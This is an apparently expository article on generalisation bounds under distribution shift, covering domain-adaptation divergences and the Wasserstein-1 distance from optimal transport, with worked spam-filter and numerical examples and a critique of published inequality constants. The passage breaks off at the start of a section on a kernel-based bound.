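# Optimal transport and the Wasserstein-1 distance as measures of distribution shift in generalisation bounds

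## Source risk, target risk and the bounds that link them

Distribution shift is a difference in distribution between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later applied to. Learning theory provides upper bounds on the model's error on the new data, given by its error on the old data plus a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. One such measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance (W1), which comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution of mass onto another as efficiently as possible. W1 is the average distance the mass travels under the plan that minimises that average. The bounds that use W1 adapt an older template, which rests on a few ideas from ordinary learning theory.

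### Risk and the ordinary bound

A hypothesis h is a candidate predictor, a function from inputs x to outputs. For a spam filter, x is an email and h(x) is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The hypothesis class H is the set from which the training algorithm chooses, for instance all linear classifiers over word counts. A loss ℓ(h(x), y) puts a number on the mistake of answering h(x) when the correct label is y; the simplest, the 0-1 loss, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of h on a distribution P is its expected loss:

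R_P(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) distributed as P.

Under the 0-1 loss, the risk is the probability that h misclassifies an example drawn from P. We cannot compute it because P is unknown. We only have a sample of n labelled examples, and the average loss over that sample is the empirical risk, R̂(h).

Since training looks for a hypothesis with low empirical risk, the empirical risk of the winner flatters it. An ordinary generalisation bound limits the flattery. In the version that Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, use, the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the n examples are independent draws from P. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

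R_P(h) ≤ R̂(h) + C_n + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

C_n is the empirical Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses of hypotheses in the class can correlate with random plus and minus signs assigned to the sample points. A class rich enough to fit pure noise has a large C_n, so its guarantee is weak. The last term allows for the chance of an unrepresentative sample; with 4,000 emails and δ = 0.05 it is about 0.064. For classes of limited complexity, both terms shrink towards zero as n grows, so with enough data the empirical risk is a reliable estimate of the true risk under P. But the guarantee holds only for P, the distribution that supplied the sample.

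### A spam filter in another inbox

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of a spam filter that a provider trains on its current users' mail and then wants to use for a new user. The current users' mail is the source domain, with distribution P_S, and the new user's mail is the target domain, with distribution P_T. A filter h has risk R_S(h) on the source domain and R_T(h) on the target domain. The ordinary bound controls R_S(h), but the new user cares only about R_T(h).

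The gap between source and target risk can be large. Pfahringer's *A semi-supervised Spam mail detector* reports figures from a 2006 contest on server-side spam filters, which have to learn from public sources because individual users' labels are unavailable (KDnuggets, 2006). In cross-validation on 4,000 labelled emails, a support vector machine had an error of 0.95% and a naive Bayes classifier had an error of 3.075%. On a second mailbox of 2,500 emails, their errors were 20.56% and 51.20%, so naive Bayes did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

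Pfahringer's tentative explanation is that the data had more than a hundred thousand attributes, which the two mailboxes used differently. The weights of a more recent filter illustrate this. Chakravorty, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP*, trained a logistic regression on public email archives, and it classified 95.41% of a held-out fifth correctly. Among the words with the strongest weights towards "legitimate" were "enron" (−5.42) and "vince" (−4.87), both ahead of "schedule" and "meeting". These words are excellent evidence of legitimate email in an archive from the energy company Enron, but next to worthless in anybody else's inbox. The held-out test could not reveal this because its emails came from the same archives.

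Shift can also leave a filter's ranking of messages largely intact while making its classifications at a fixed threshold much less accurate. Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *CyberCane*, set the thresholds of several phishing filters to flag 1% of the legitimate mail in older public collections. On a 2025 collection, the same thresholds flagged 20.2–22.9%. A hospital with 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get some 2,000 false alarms instead of the expected 100. Yet the filters still ranked phishing above legitimate mail well, and thresholds chosen on the new mail worked. This is consistent with an older, milder result in *Dirichlet-Enhanced Spam Filtering based on Biased Samples*, where Bickel and Scheffer tested an uncorrected filter on nine simulated accounts and found an AUC (the probability that a filter scores a random spam message above a random legitimate one) of about 0.99.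 Unlike AUC, the misclassification risk that the bounds address depends on the threshold.

### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x), or equally as P(x|y)P(y), and one can classify shifts by which factor changes. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) aims to reconcile the literature's competing terms, and gives a definition and a small numerical example for each kind of shift.

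Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. In one example, the training inputs form two clumps on a line, centred at −2 and 2, while the test inputs form clumps centred at −1 and 1. In both datasets, the positive label becomes likely to the right of zero. Bickel and Scheffer model spam this way, with professional, recreational, American and Chinese users receiving very different mail but agreeing on what spam is.

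Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). Moreno-Torres and colleagues keep the clumps at −2 and 2 but change the labelling rule, so that the positive class becomes the band between them. The email equivalent is what *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) calls gray mail, messages that one user could reasonably count as spam and another as welcome. Even an optimal filter must do badly on such mail unless it accounts for the user's preferences.

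Label shift (Moreno-Torres and colleagues call it prior probability shift) is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, two classes may go from equal shares to 70% and 30% while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Label shift usually changes P(x) and P(y|x) as well. If spam becomes more common, an ambiguous message is more likely to be spam than before. Moreno-Torres and colleagues therefore reserve "covariate shift" for problems where the input determines the label, and "label shift" for problems where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, drop this causal condition and divide shift into a part in X and a part in Y given X, the division that matters for the bounds.

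The standard correction for pure covariate shift is to weight each source example by p_T(x)/p_S(x), the ratio of the target and source densities at that input, which makes the weighted source risk equal to the target risk. Bickel and Scheffer estimated such weights by training a classifier to distinguish the labelled email collection from the user's inbox, and reduced 1 − AUC by 35–40% when the inbox was large. The correction became less effective as they made the labelled data less like the test accounts. The collection then had no examples in some regions where the user received mail, and weighting cannot supply missing examples. A bound based on a distance between the distributions does not require them to overlap.

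The options for handling a shift also depend on how much the learner can observe of the target. In domain adaptation the learner has labelled source data and some access to the target, typically through unlabelled examples, whereas in domain generalisation it has no target data. An email provider can face both problems. Privacy law may forbid its staff to read or label a customer's messages, but an automated procedure can still use the inbox as unlabelled data for domain adaptation. A new customer's inbox is empty, so the problem is domain generalisation.

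### The three-part template

Neither problem is soluble for arbitrary pairs of domains. Dhouib (2020), in *Contributions to unsupervised domain adaptation*, compares the learner to someone faced with a foreign language and no teacher, who can guess at words if the language is related to their own and is lost if it is not. The template of Ben-David and colleagues turns relatedness into two numbers. For every hypothesis h in the class,

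R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + D(P_S, P_T) + λ.

The first term is the source risk, which training makes small and the ordinary bound lets one estimate. D is a divergence between the two distributions of inputs, and it needs no labels. The third term is the joint error, the smallest sum of source and target risk that any single hypothesis in the class achieves:

λ = min over h′ in H of [R_S(h′) + R_T(h′)].

The proof takes four lines. Let f_S and f_T be the true labelling functions of the two domains, and write R_S(h, h′) for the probability that h and h′ disagree on an input from the source, so that R_S(h) is short for R_S(h, f_S); likewise for the target. Disagreement obeys the triangle inequality: if h and h′ differ on an email, then any third function must differ from at least one of them there. Suppose further that D is large enough that, for every pair of hypotheses in the class,

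|R_S(h, h′) − R_T(h, h′)| ≤ D(P_S, P_T).

Now let g be the hypothesis that attains the minimum in λ. Then

R_T(h) ≤ R_T(g) + R_T(h, g)
 ≤ R_T(g) + R_S(h, g) + D(P_S, P_T)
 ≤ R_T(g) + R_S(h) + R_S(g) + D(P_S, P_T)
 = R_S(h) + D(P_S, P_T) + λ.

The first line uses the triangle inequality on the target, and the third uses it on the source. The second replaces a target disagreement with a source disagreement and adds D to bound the difference between them. The divergence enters only here, so any quantity that bounds this difference can replace D, and researchers have tried many. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (Redko, Habrard and Sebban, 2016) keeps the same steps and replaces D with W1.

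λ is the awkward term. It absorbs whatever the comparison of inputs leaves out, concept shift above all. Suppose two users receive exactly the same mail and disagree about a tenth of it. D is then zero, but whatever a filter answers on a disputed message it is wrong for one of them, so λ is at least 0.1. Under pure covariate shift λ vanishes if the class contains the true labelling function, though a class too simple for one of the domains brings it back. And nobody can estimate λ without target labels. Ben-David and colleagues are frank about this: with enough labelled target data to measure it, one would have no need to adapt a source classifier in the first place. In their own experiments they judged λ negligible and dropped it, which was reasonable for product reviews, where "excellent" is praise in every department, but is a judgement about the task that no unlabelled data can confirm.

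The template can also be loose when there is no shift. Mansour and colleagues consider the extreme case of a class with a single hypothesis. If it errs on 10% of both source and target, D is zero and λ is 0.2, so the template gives 0.3, three times the true risk. They prove an alternative bound that compares h with the best source hypothesis instead of the true labels, and it gives 0.1 here. Neither bound is always tighter than the other, and theirs also contains terms that depend on target labels.

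### The first divergences

An obvious candidate for D is the variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues prove a bound with it and then reject it on two counts. Finite samples do not suffice to estimate it for arbitrary distributions, and it is needlessly strict, since it ranges over sets that no hypothesis in the class could ever pick out. The H-divergence keeps only the sets that matter:

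d_H(P_S, P_T) = 2 max over h in H of |P_S(h(x) = 1) − P_T(h(x) = 1)|

The proof needs the version for disagreements, the HΔH-divergence, in which the sets are those where two hypotheses h and h′ give different answers. Half of this divergence is exactly the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of |R_S(h, h′) − R_T(h, h′)|, so it is the smallest value that satisfies the condition on D.

The H-divergence measures how well the best classifier in H can tell source inputs, labelled 0, from target inputs, labelled 1. If H contains the opposite of each of its members, the divergence between the samples is 2(1 − e), where e is the sum of that classifier's error rates on the two domains. The divergence ranges from 0, when the classifier does no better than chance (e = 1), to 2, when it separates the domains perfectly (e = 0). Finding the best classifier is intractable for most classes, so in practice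 people train an ordinary one and accept an underestimate of the divergence.

Working from samples adds a further term to the bound. For a class of VC dimension V (a measure of its capacity) and m unlabelled inputs from each domain, the term is 4√((2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m). Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews with V = 1,601 and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per domain. At m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05 the term is about 9.7, although the quantity being bounded cannot exceed 1. They left the term out and did not claim that the resulting numbers were meaningful in themselves. They found that source domains with a greater estimated divergence from the target gave higher target error, which is evidence for the bound's ordering of source domains but not for its size.

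The discrepancy distance of Mansour and colleagues extends the idea from disagreement between classifiers to other losses:

disc(P_S, P_T) = max over h, h′ in H of |E_S[ℓ(h′(x), h(x))] − E_T[ℓ(h′(x), h(x))]|,

where E_S and E_T are averages over source and target inputs. For the 0-1 loss it equals half the HΔH-divergence. It covers regression too, and the four-line proof goes through unchanged for any symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the absolute error. (The squared error does not obey it.) For classes of finite complexity, the discrepancy between a sample of n points and its source distribution falls at the rate √(log n / n). It can be zero for two different distributions: if every hypothesis in the class reads only the first coordinate of the input, a change confined to the second has no effect on it.

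Redko and colleagues object that neither divergence directly accounts for the geometry of the data. Suppose all the source inputs are at 0 on the real line, all the target inputs are at a nonzero point t, and H is the set of classifiers that output 1 on one side of a threshold. Some threshold between 0 and t separates the domains perfectly, however small t is, so the HΔH-divergence is 2, its maximum, and the bound is vacuous. Geometry can affect either divergence only through the class and the loss. If H instead consists of the lines through the origin with slope between −1 and 1, and the loss is the absolute error, the discrepancy between the same two domains is 2|t|, because functions that change slowly cannot disagree much more at t than at 0. W1 is |t| for any class, and a bound that uses it has to assume explicitly that the hypotheses change slowly.

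## Optimal transport cost and the Wasserstein distances

When every source input lies at 0 and every target input at t, there is only one way to move the source onto the target, and W1 is |t|. With more points, we can choose which source mass goes to which target point. For example, suppose the source points are 0, 1 and 2 and the target points are 1, 2 and 6, each with mass 1/3. Two of the target points coincide with source points, so it is not obvious whether the mass there should move.

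### From maps to couplings

Gaspard Monge posed the general problem in 1781, using the example of an engineer who digs soil out of ditches to build ramparts and wants to carry it as short a distance as possible. Let the ground cost c(x, x′) be the cost of moving one unit of mass from x to x′. Monge looked for a map T that sends each source point x to a destination T(x). If X has the source distribution P_S, then T(X) must have the target distribution P_T. Among the maps that satisfy this condition, he wanted the one with the smallest average cost, E[c(X, T(X))].

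In the example, a map is a one-to-one assignment of three points to three points, so there are six maps. Let the ground cost be the distance |x − x′|. Moving each point to the next target in order (0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 6) covers distances of 1, 1 and 4, which average 2. Leaving the mass at 1 and 2 in place and moving the mass at 0 to 6 covers distances of 0, 0 and 6, which also average 2. Two other assignments have the same average, and the remaining two, which move some mass to the left, average 8/3. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, compares such ties to shifting books along a shelf, where one can either push the whole row along or leave the overlapping books in place and carry the rest past them.

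In Monge's formulation, a map cannot split the mass at a point. No map can therefore take a single point to two points, or a sample of three emails to a sample of four, since no combination of thirds makes a quarter. If no single point of the source carries positive mass, some map always exists, but there may still be no best one. In Peyré's example, the source is spread evenly along a vertical segment and the target is spread evenly over two parallel copies of it, one unit to the left and one unit to the right. Every point must travel at least 1. A map can bring the average distance arbitrarily close to 1 by cutting the segment into tiny cells, sending the lower half of each cell left and the upper half right, and stretching each half to the length of the cell. No map achieves an average of exactly 1, because that would require splitting the mass at each point between left and right.

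In the 1940s the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich removed the difficulty by letting mass split. He replaced the map with a coupling, a joint distribution γ of a pair (X, X′) in which X has distribution P_S and X′ has distribution P_T. For finitely many points, γ is a table whose entry in row x and column x′ is the mass that goes from x to x′. The rows add up to the source masses and the columns to the target masses. The total cost is linear in the entries, so finding the cheapest coupling is a linear programme. A coupling always exists, because drawing X and X′ independently gives one. In the example, the independent coupling spreads every source point over all three targets at an average cost of 20/9, or about 2.22, which is slightly worse than 2.

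The Wasserstein distance of order p, for p ≥ 1, takes a distance as ground cost and raises it to the power p:

W_p(P_S, P_T) = ( min over couplings γ of E[c(X, X′)^p] )^(1/p).

For p = 1, W_p is W1, the least expected moving distance, also called the earth mover's distance. W_p is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality, and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. It is finite whenever both distributions have a finite p-th moment.

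A larger order p gives long moves more weight. With p = 2, the plan that moves every point in order costs (1 + 1 + 16)/3 = 6, while the plan that moves one point from 0 to 6 costs 36/3 = 12. Moving in order is now the only optimal plan, and W2 is √6, about 2.45. In general W1 ≤ W_p, because the average of a set of distances never exceeds the p-th root of the average of their p-th powers. Replacing W1 with W2 in a risk bound therefore keeps the bound valid but makes it looser.

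### Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality

A risk is an expectation, so a generalisation bound needs to know how much an expectation can change when P_T replaces P_S. Couplings do not obviously answer that question. The link is a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein:

W1(P_S, P_T) = max over 1-Lipschitz f of ( E_T[f] − E_S[f] ).

A function is 1-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ c(x, x′) for all x and x′, so that on the real line its slope never exceeds 1 in either direction. The theorem has an easy half and a hard half, and the bounds need only the easy one, that no 1-Lipschitz function has a gap larger than W1. To prove it, take any coupling of the two distributions. Since X has distribution P_S and X′ has distribution P_T,

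E_T[f] − E_S[f] = E[f(X′) − f(X)] ≤ E[c(X, X′)].

The left-hand side does not depend on the coupling, so the inequality also holds for the cheapest one, whose cost is W1. If f has Lipschitz constant L instead of 1, dividing it by L gives

|E_T[f] − E_S[f]| ≤ L · W1(P_S, P_T).

When f is the loss of a hypothesis, this is already most of a generalisation bound.

The hard part is showing that some 1-Lipschitz function attains W1, which follows from linear-programming duality. Suppose a haulier offers to buy the mass at each source point x for u(x) and sell it at each target point x′ for v(x′). The customer accepts only if the mark-up v(x′) − u(x) never exceeds the customer's own cost c(x, x′) of moving the mass from x to x′. By duality, the haulier's maximum profit equals the minimum transport cost. If the cost is a distance, the haulier can use a single price function for buying and selling.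 Define w(x′) as the smallest value of u(x) + c(x, x′) over all x. The triangle inequality makes w 1-Lipschitz, and v ≤ w ≤ u at every point, so the haulier earns at least as much by using w for both prices.

The average distance under any coupling is an upper bound on W1, and the difference between the means of any 1-Lipschitz function on the two distributions is a lower bound. If the two bounds are equal, both the coupling and the function are optimal. In the example, the function f(x) = x has mean 1 on the source and 3 on the target, a difference of 2. The two plans above also have an average distance of 2, so W1 is 2. They tie because neither moves mass to the left, and any such plan has an average distance equal to the difference in means.

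The bound can also be loose because W1 is a maximum over all 1-Lipschitz functions, and a model's loss need not resemble the function that attains it. For example, f(x) = |x − 2| is 1-Lipschitz, but its mean rises from 1 to 5/3, an increase of only a third of W1. The mean of f(x) = 6 − x falls by 2, so a model with that loss would do better on the target than on the source.

### Two cases with a formula

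On the real line nobody has to search for the best plan. Write F_S(x) and F_T(x) for the cumulative distributions, the probabilities that an input is at most x. Then

W1(P_S, P_T) = ∫ |F_S(x) − F_T(x)| dx.

The integrand is the net mass that has to cross the point x, and integrating it over x adds up the distance travelled. In the example, F_S exceeds F_T by 1/3 everywhere from 0 to 6 (1/3 against 0 from 0 to 1, 2/3 against 1/3 from 1 to 2, and 1 against 2/3 from 2 to 6), so the integral is 6 × 1/3 = 2. Matching quantiles gives a plan that is optimal for every p ≥ 1. The lowest tenth of the source goes to the lowest tenth of the target, and so on upwards. For two samples of equal size, this means sorting both and pairing the points in order.

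In more than one dimension there is no natural order to sort by, but W1 is still easy to compute for a pure translation. Suppose a Gaussian with mean m is shifted to mean m + t and keeps its covariance. Adding t to every point moves each one a distance ‖t‖, so W1 is at most ‖t‖. The function f(x) = ⟨x, t⟩/‖t‖, which measures position along t, is 1-Lipschitz, and its mean differs by exactly ‖t‖ between the two distributions, so W1 = ‖t‖. The same argument works for any distribution with a finite mean. W1 between a distribution and its translation therefore doesn't depend on the distribution's spread, whereas most other measures of shift do.

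### Total variation, KL divergence and MMD

Replacing the 1-Lipschitz functions in the dual formula for W1 with another class of functions gives a different distance. Statisticians call these distances integral probability metrics. They include the discrepancy distance, whose functions are the losses between pairs of hypotheses. Two members of the family are direct alternatives to W1.

Total variation (TV), the variation distance that Ben-David and colleagues rejected as a divergence, is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. Equivalently, it is the largest gap in expectation over all functions with values between 0 and 1, including discontinuous ones. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, point out that TV is also a transport cost, the smallest probability over all couplings that X and X′ differ. The ground cost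 is 1 for a move of any length and 0 for staying put.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses functions that one can build from a kernel, a similarity score such as k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²). Weighted sums of such bumps, and their limits, form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), whose norm is large for functions that are tall or change quickly. MMD is the largest gap over functions with norm at most 1. It needs no optimisation, because its square has a closed form:

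MMD² = E[k(X, X̃)] + E[k(X′, X̃′)] − 2E[k(X, X′)],

where X and X̃ are independent draws from the source and X′ and X̃′ independent draws from the target.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P_S‖P_T), is the average, over the source, of the logarithm of the ratio of the source density to the target density. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if the source has mass anywhere the target has none.

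| | Compares | Two point masses, t > 0 apart | Points 0, 1, 2 against 1, 2, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | expectations of functions with slope at most 1 | t | 2 |
| TV | expectations of functions between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| KL | densities, point by point | infinite | infinite |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 | expectations of functions in the unit ball of the RKHS | √(2 − 2exp(−t²/2)) | 0.47 |

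The four quantities differ most when the supports are disjoint, as with the two point masses. TV is 1 and KL is infinite at any nonzero distance t between the points. The MMD grows like t at first, then levels off at √2 once the points are a few kernel widths apart. Only W1 keeps growing in proportion to t. In the three-point example, moving the last target from 6 to 600 raises W1 from 2 to 200 and leaves the other three unchanged to any practical precision. The MMD levels off because the kernel is Gaussian. With the kernel −|x − x′|, which gives the energy distance, the squared MMD between the two point masses is 2t, which grows without bound.

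This matters because two finite samples of continuous data nearly always have disjoint supports, even when they come from the same distribution. The TV between them is then 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. In an example from Gibbs and Su, the standardised number of heads in n coin tosses approaches a normal distribution as n grows, but its TV from the normal is 1 for every n, because it takes only finitely many values and the normal gives those values probability zero.

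Nor is W1 simply a more forgiving version of TV. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) has a pair of sequences that separate the two. The density 1 + sin(2πnx) on the interval from 0 to 1 oscillates ever faster around the uniform density as n grows. Its W1 from the uniform distribution is 1/(2πn), which tends to zero, since the surplus mass only has to reach the trough next door, while TV stays at 1/π, about 0.32. In the other sequence, mass 1 − 1/n sits at 0 and mass 1/n sits at n. TV from the point mass at 0 is 1/n and vanishes, but W1 is always 1, because the stray mass moves away as fast as it shrinks. (W2 is √n and goes to infinity.)

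The last sequence needs unlimited room. If no two points are further apart than some diameter, then

W1 ≤ diameter × TV.

Gibbs and Su prove the inequality in one line. The distance from X to X′ is zero if they coincide and at most the diameter if they differ, so the expected distance is at most the diameter times the probability that they differ. Choosing the coupling that minimises this probability gives the result. In the three-point example, on the interval from 0 to 6, the right-hand side is 6 × 1/3 = 2 and the inequality is an equality, since the only mass that has to move crosses the whole interval. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) extends the inequality to order p, with W_p^p at most TV times the p-th power of the diameter. For p = 2 this bound is 12, while the true value of W_2^2 is 6. An inequality in the opposite direction exists only if there is a minimum distance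 between distinct points, which is not the case for continuous data.

### Does W1 give tighter bounds?

Redko and colleagues draw a strong conclusion from this inequality. They write it as part of a chain,

W1 ≤ diameter × TV ≤ √(2 × diameter × KL),

and infer that a generalisation bound with W1 is tighter than one with TV, and tighter than earlier bounds based on Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL. The inference does not follow, because W1 and TV do not enter a bound with the same multiplier.

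Suppose that the loss, as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant L and takes values between 0 and M. The coupling argument bounds the difference between its source and target expectations by both L × W1 and M × TV. The diameter inequality gives L × W1 ≤ L × diameter × TV, which guarantees that the W1 bound is at least as tight as the TV bound only if L × diameter is at most M. If the loss uses its whole range, it needs a distance of at least M/L to go from 0 to M, so L × diameter is at least M, and far more for a steep loss on a wide domain. For such a loss, the diameter inequality therefore guarantees that the W1 bound is at least as tight only when L × diameter equals M.

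Both outcomes occur with the same source and loss. Let the source points be 0, 1 and 2 as before, and let the loss be min(x, 1), so L = 1 and M = 1. The expected loss on the source is 2/3.

- With targets 1, 2 and 6, the target expectation is 1, a rise of 1/3. The TV limit is 1/3, which is exact. The W1 limit is 2, which is vacuous for a loss that never exceeds 1.
- With targets 0.1, 1.1 and 2.1, the target expectation is 0.7, a rise of 0.03. The W1 limit is 0.1. The TV limit is 1, because no source point coincides with a target point, and it is now the vacuous one.

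(Redko and colleagues use the L1 norm of the difference, which is twice TV as defined here. That doubles the TV limit in the case of the distant target to 2/3, still only a third of the W1 limit.)

W1 gives a smaller limit than TV when the ratio W1/TV, which has units of distance, is less than M/L, the shortest distance over which the loss can cover its full range. This favours W1 when the shift moves a lot of mass a short way, and TV when it moves a little mass a long way. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, a small translation t gives a TV of about 0.4‖t‖/σ and a W1 of ‖t‖. For a loss between 0 and 1, W1 then gives the smaller limit if L is below about 0.4/σ, which means the loss needs at least about two and a half standard deviations to go from 0 to 1. The domain here has infinite diameter, so the chain of inequalities doesn't help with the comparison.

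The two bounds can be combined. Between points x and x′, the loss changes by at most L·c(x, x′) and also by at most M, so the transport cost with ground cost min(L·c(x, x′), M) is also a valid bound, and it never exceeds either of the other two. It equals 1/3 and 0.1 in the two cases above. With L = 1 and M = 2, it is the distance that Peyré calls the flat norm, which restricts both the slope and the size of the test functions.

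The constants in the chain are also wrong. The step from TV to KL is Pinsker's inequality, which in the convention of Gibbs and Su is 2 × TV² ≤ KL. Combined with the diameter inequality, it gives

W1 ≤ diameter × √(KL/2).

In their chain of inequalities bounding W1, Redko and colleagues put the diameter inside the square root, when it should be outside. Changing units from metres to centimetres suggests an error, because it multiplies W1 by 100 but their bound by only 10. Two points 100 apart give a counterexample. Suppose the source puts mass 0.5 on each point, and the target puts 0.6 on one and 0.4 on the other. A tenth of the mass has to travel 100, so W1 is 10. KL(P_S‖P_T) is 0.0204, so the printed bound is 2.02 and the corrected one is 10.1. The printed bound is safe only for diameters up to 4. The error does not affect their theorems, which do not use the chain, but it would matter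 to anyone calculating values from it.

Redko and colleagues can leave out L because their ground cost is the distance between x and x′ as the kernel represents them, and they assume that the loss has norm at most 1 in the corresponding RKHS, which makes it 1-Lipschitz in that distance. The factor is absorbed into the choice of ground cost. Their proof first bounds the difference in expected loss by the MMD, then replaces the MMD with W1 under the kernel distance, which is at least as large. Under their assumptions, the MMD bound is therefore at least as tight, and the MMD has a closed form. The case for W1 is stronger for losses that are Lipschitz in an ordinary distance but have a large RKHS norm or lie outside the RKHS.

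### The choice of ground cost

The W1 distance between two distributions depends on the distance chosen between points. If every one of 10,000 coordinates shifts by 0.1, W1 is 10 under the Euclidean distance, 1,000 under the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, and 0.1 under the largest absolute coordinate difference. For a table of ages in years and incomes in pounds, the unscaled Euclidean distance makes W1 mostly a measure of how incomes differ.

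Images raise a more basic difficulty than units, because the Euclidean distance between two images may not reflect how far an object has moved. Consider black images of 28 by 28 pixels with a white line one pixel wide, where black is 0 and white is 1, and treat each image as a point with 784 coordinates. Moving a vertical line to the right changes 56 pixels whether it moves one column or ten, so the Euclidean distance between the original and the shifted image is √56, or 7.48, in both cases. Replacing the vertical line with a horizontal one changes only 54 pixels, since the two lines cross in one, and the distance is 7.35. The vertical line is therefore closer to a horizontal line than to a vertical line in the next column. If every source image has the line in column 10, W1 is 7.48 whether the target images have it in column 11 or column 20. On such images W1 is as insensitive to distance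 as TV, which people criticise for this.

W1 takes other values when it is computed on a representation, meaning the features that a model computes from an input before its final prediction. If the representation records the position of the line in pixels, W1 between the represented domains is 1 for a move of one column and 10 for a move of ten. If it records only whether the line is vertical or horizontal, W1 is 0 in both cases. Each value depends on what is being compared, and none is the true distance between the domains. There is also a risk that a representation puts two different distributions at distance zero by discarding useful information. If the position of the line is related to the label, no hypothesis that uses the orientation-only representation can recover that position.

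Even so, distances between representations are the usual choice for images. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a common score for image generators, passes real and generated images through a neural network, fits a Gaussian to each set of features, and takes the squared W2 between the two Gaussians. Peyré also describes the Kernel Inception Distance, which estimates a squared MMD in the same feature space. Both scores depend on which network computes the features.

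If a representation stretches distances by a factor of at most a, then W1 between the represented domains is at most a times W1 between the raw ones, because any coupling of the inputs gives a coupling of their representations. Shrinking the features can therefore make W1 as small as one likes. For example, dividing every feature by 100 divides W1 by 100, but the final layer of the model then has to be 100 times as steep to make the same predictions, so L × W1 stays the same. A value of W1 therefore can't be used to assess risk without a Lipschitz constant defined for the same distance on the same space.

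## Bounding target risk with the Wasserstein-1 distance

By duality, W1 limits how much the expectation of a function with a known Lipschitz constant can change between domains. In the three-part template, that function is the disagreement between two hypotheses. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2018) worked out its Lipschitz constant in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, and the rest of their proof repeats the four lines of Ben-David and colleagues.

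### Hypotheses that change slowly

Suppose that the labelling function f and every hypothesis in the class take values between 0 and 1, and that each hypothesis has a Lipschitz constant of at most K. The loss is the absolute error, so R_S(h) is the average of |h(x) − f(x)| over the source. (If the labels are 0 or 1 and a model predicts 1 with probability h(x), this is its probability of error.) R_S(h, g) is still the average disagreement between two hypotheses, which is now the average of |h(x) − g(x)| over the source.

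Take any two inputs x and x′. By the triangle inequality,

|h(x) − g(x)| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| + |h(x′) − g(x′)| + |g(x′) − g(x)|.

The first and last terms on the right are each at most K·c(x, x′). The disagreement at x therefore exceeds the disagreement at x′ by at most 2K·c(x, x′). Since x and x′ can swap roles, the disagreement is a 2K-Lipschitz function. The factor of 2 covers the case where h rises while g falls. Duality then gives

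R_T(h, g) ≤ R_S(h, g) + 2K·W1(P_S, P_T).

The same holds with source and target swapped, so 2K·W1 meets the template's condition on D, and the four lines give

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + 2K·W1(P_S, P_T) + λ.

For example, let R_S(h) = 0.05, K = 0.5, W1 = 0.2 and λ = 0.02. The shift term is 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the bound is 0.27. With K = 10 and the other values unchanged, the shift term is 4 and the bound is 4.07, which is vacuous because the absolute error never exceeds 1. The bound reaches 1 when K is about 2.3. When K = 10, the output can go from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1, and inputs move 0.2 on average, so under these assumptions every prediction could flip.

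Even 0.27 is a weak guarantee for a classifier that answers 1 whenever h(x) is above 0.5. With labels of 0 and 1, it errs only where |h(x) − f(x)| is at least 0.5, so its error rate can be up to twice the risk, or 0.54. Shen and colleagues introduce the target risk as a probability of misclassification but prove their theorem for the absolute error, so readers have to double the bound to apply it to this classifier's error rate.

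### A labelling function common to both domains

Shen and colleagues assume that the two domains share one labelling function f, yet their bound still contains λ, because f may lie outside the hypothesis class. If f is K-Lipschitz, λ drops out. The derivation of the factor 2K uses only the Lipschitz constant of g, so f can take the place of g. Since R_T(h, f) is just R_T(h), the result is

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + 2K·W1(P_S, P_T).

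In the example, this lowers the bound from 0.27 to 0.25. If f has a different Lipschitz constant K_f, the factor 2K becomes K + K_f. Chen and Xia use K·W1 for the movement of the inputs and a separate concept-shift term for the change in the labels.

A labelling function with values 0 and 1 is Lipschitz only if there is a gap between the classes. If the nearest inputs with different labels are 0.5 apart, K_f is 2. If the classes touch, K_f is infinite and the bound needs λ again. For example, suppose the source inputs are uniform on the interval from −1 to 1, the target inputs are the same inputs shifted 0.02 to the right, and in both domains the label is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. The best K-Lipschitz hypothesis is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 with slope K and equals 0.5 at zero. Its average error is 1/(8K) on each domain, so λ is 1/(4K).

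With K = 2.5, the ramp has a source risk of 0.05, λ is 0.1 and the shift term is 0.1, so the bound is 0.25. The true target risk is still 0.05. A flatter ramp with K = 1 raises the bound to 0.415 by increasing the source risk and λ, and a steeper one with K = 10 raises it to 0.44 by increasing the shift term. No choice of K brings the bound below about 0.245. The Lipschitz assumption therefore loosens the bound even when the labelling rule is simple and stays the same.

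### The earlier bound with a kernel

The bound of Redko and colleagues has no K:

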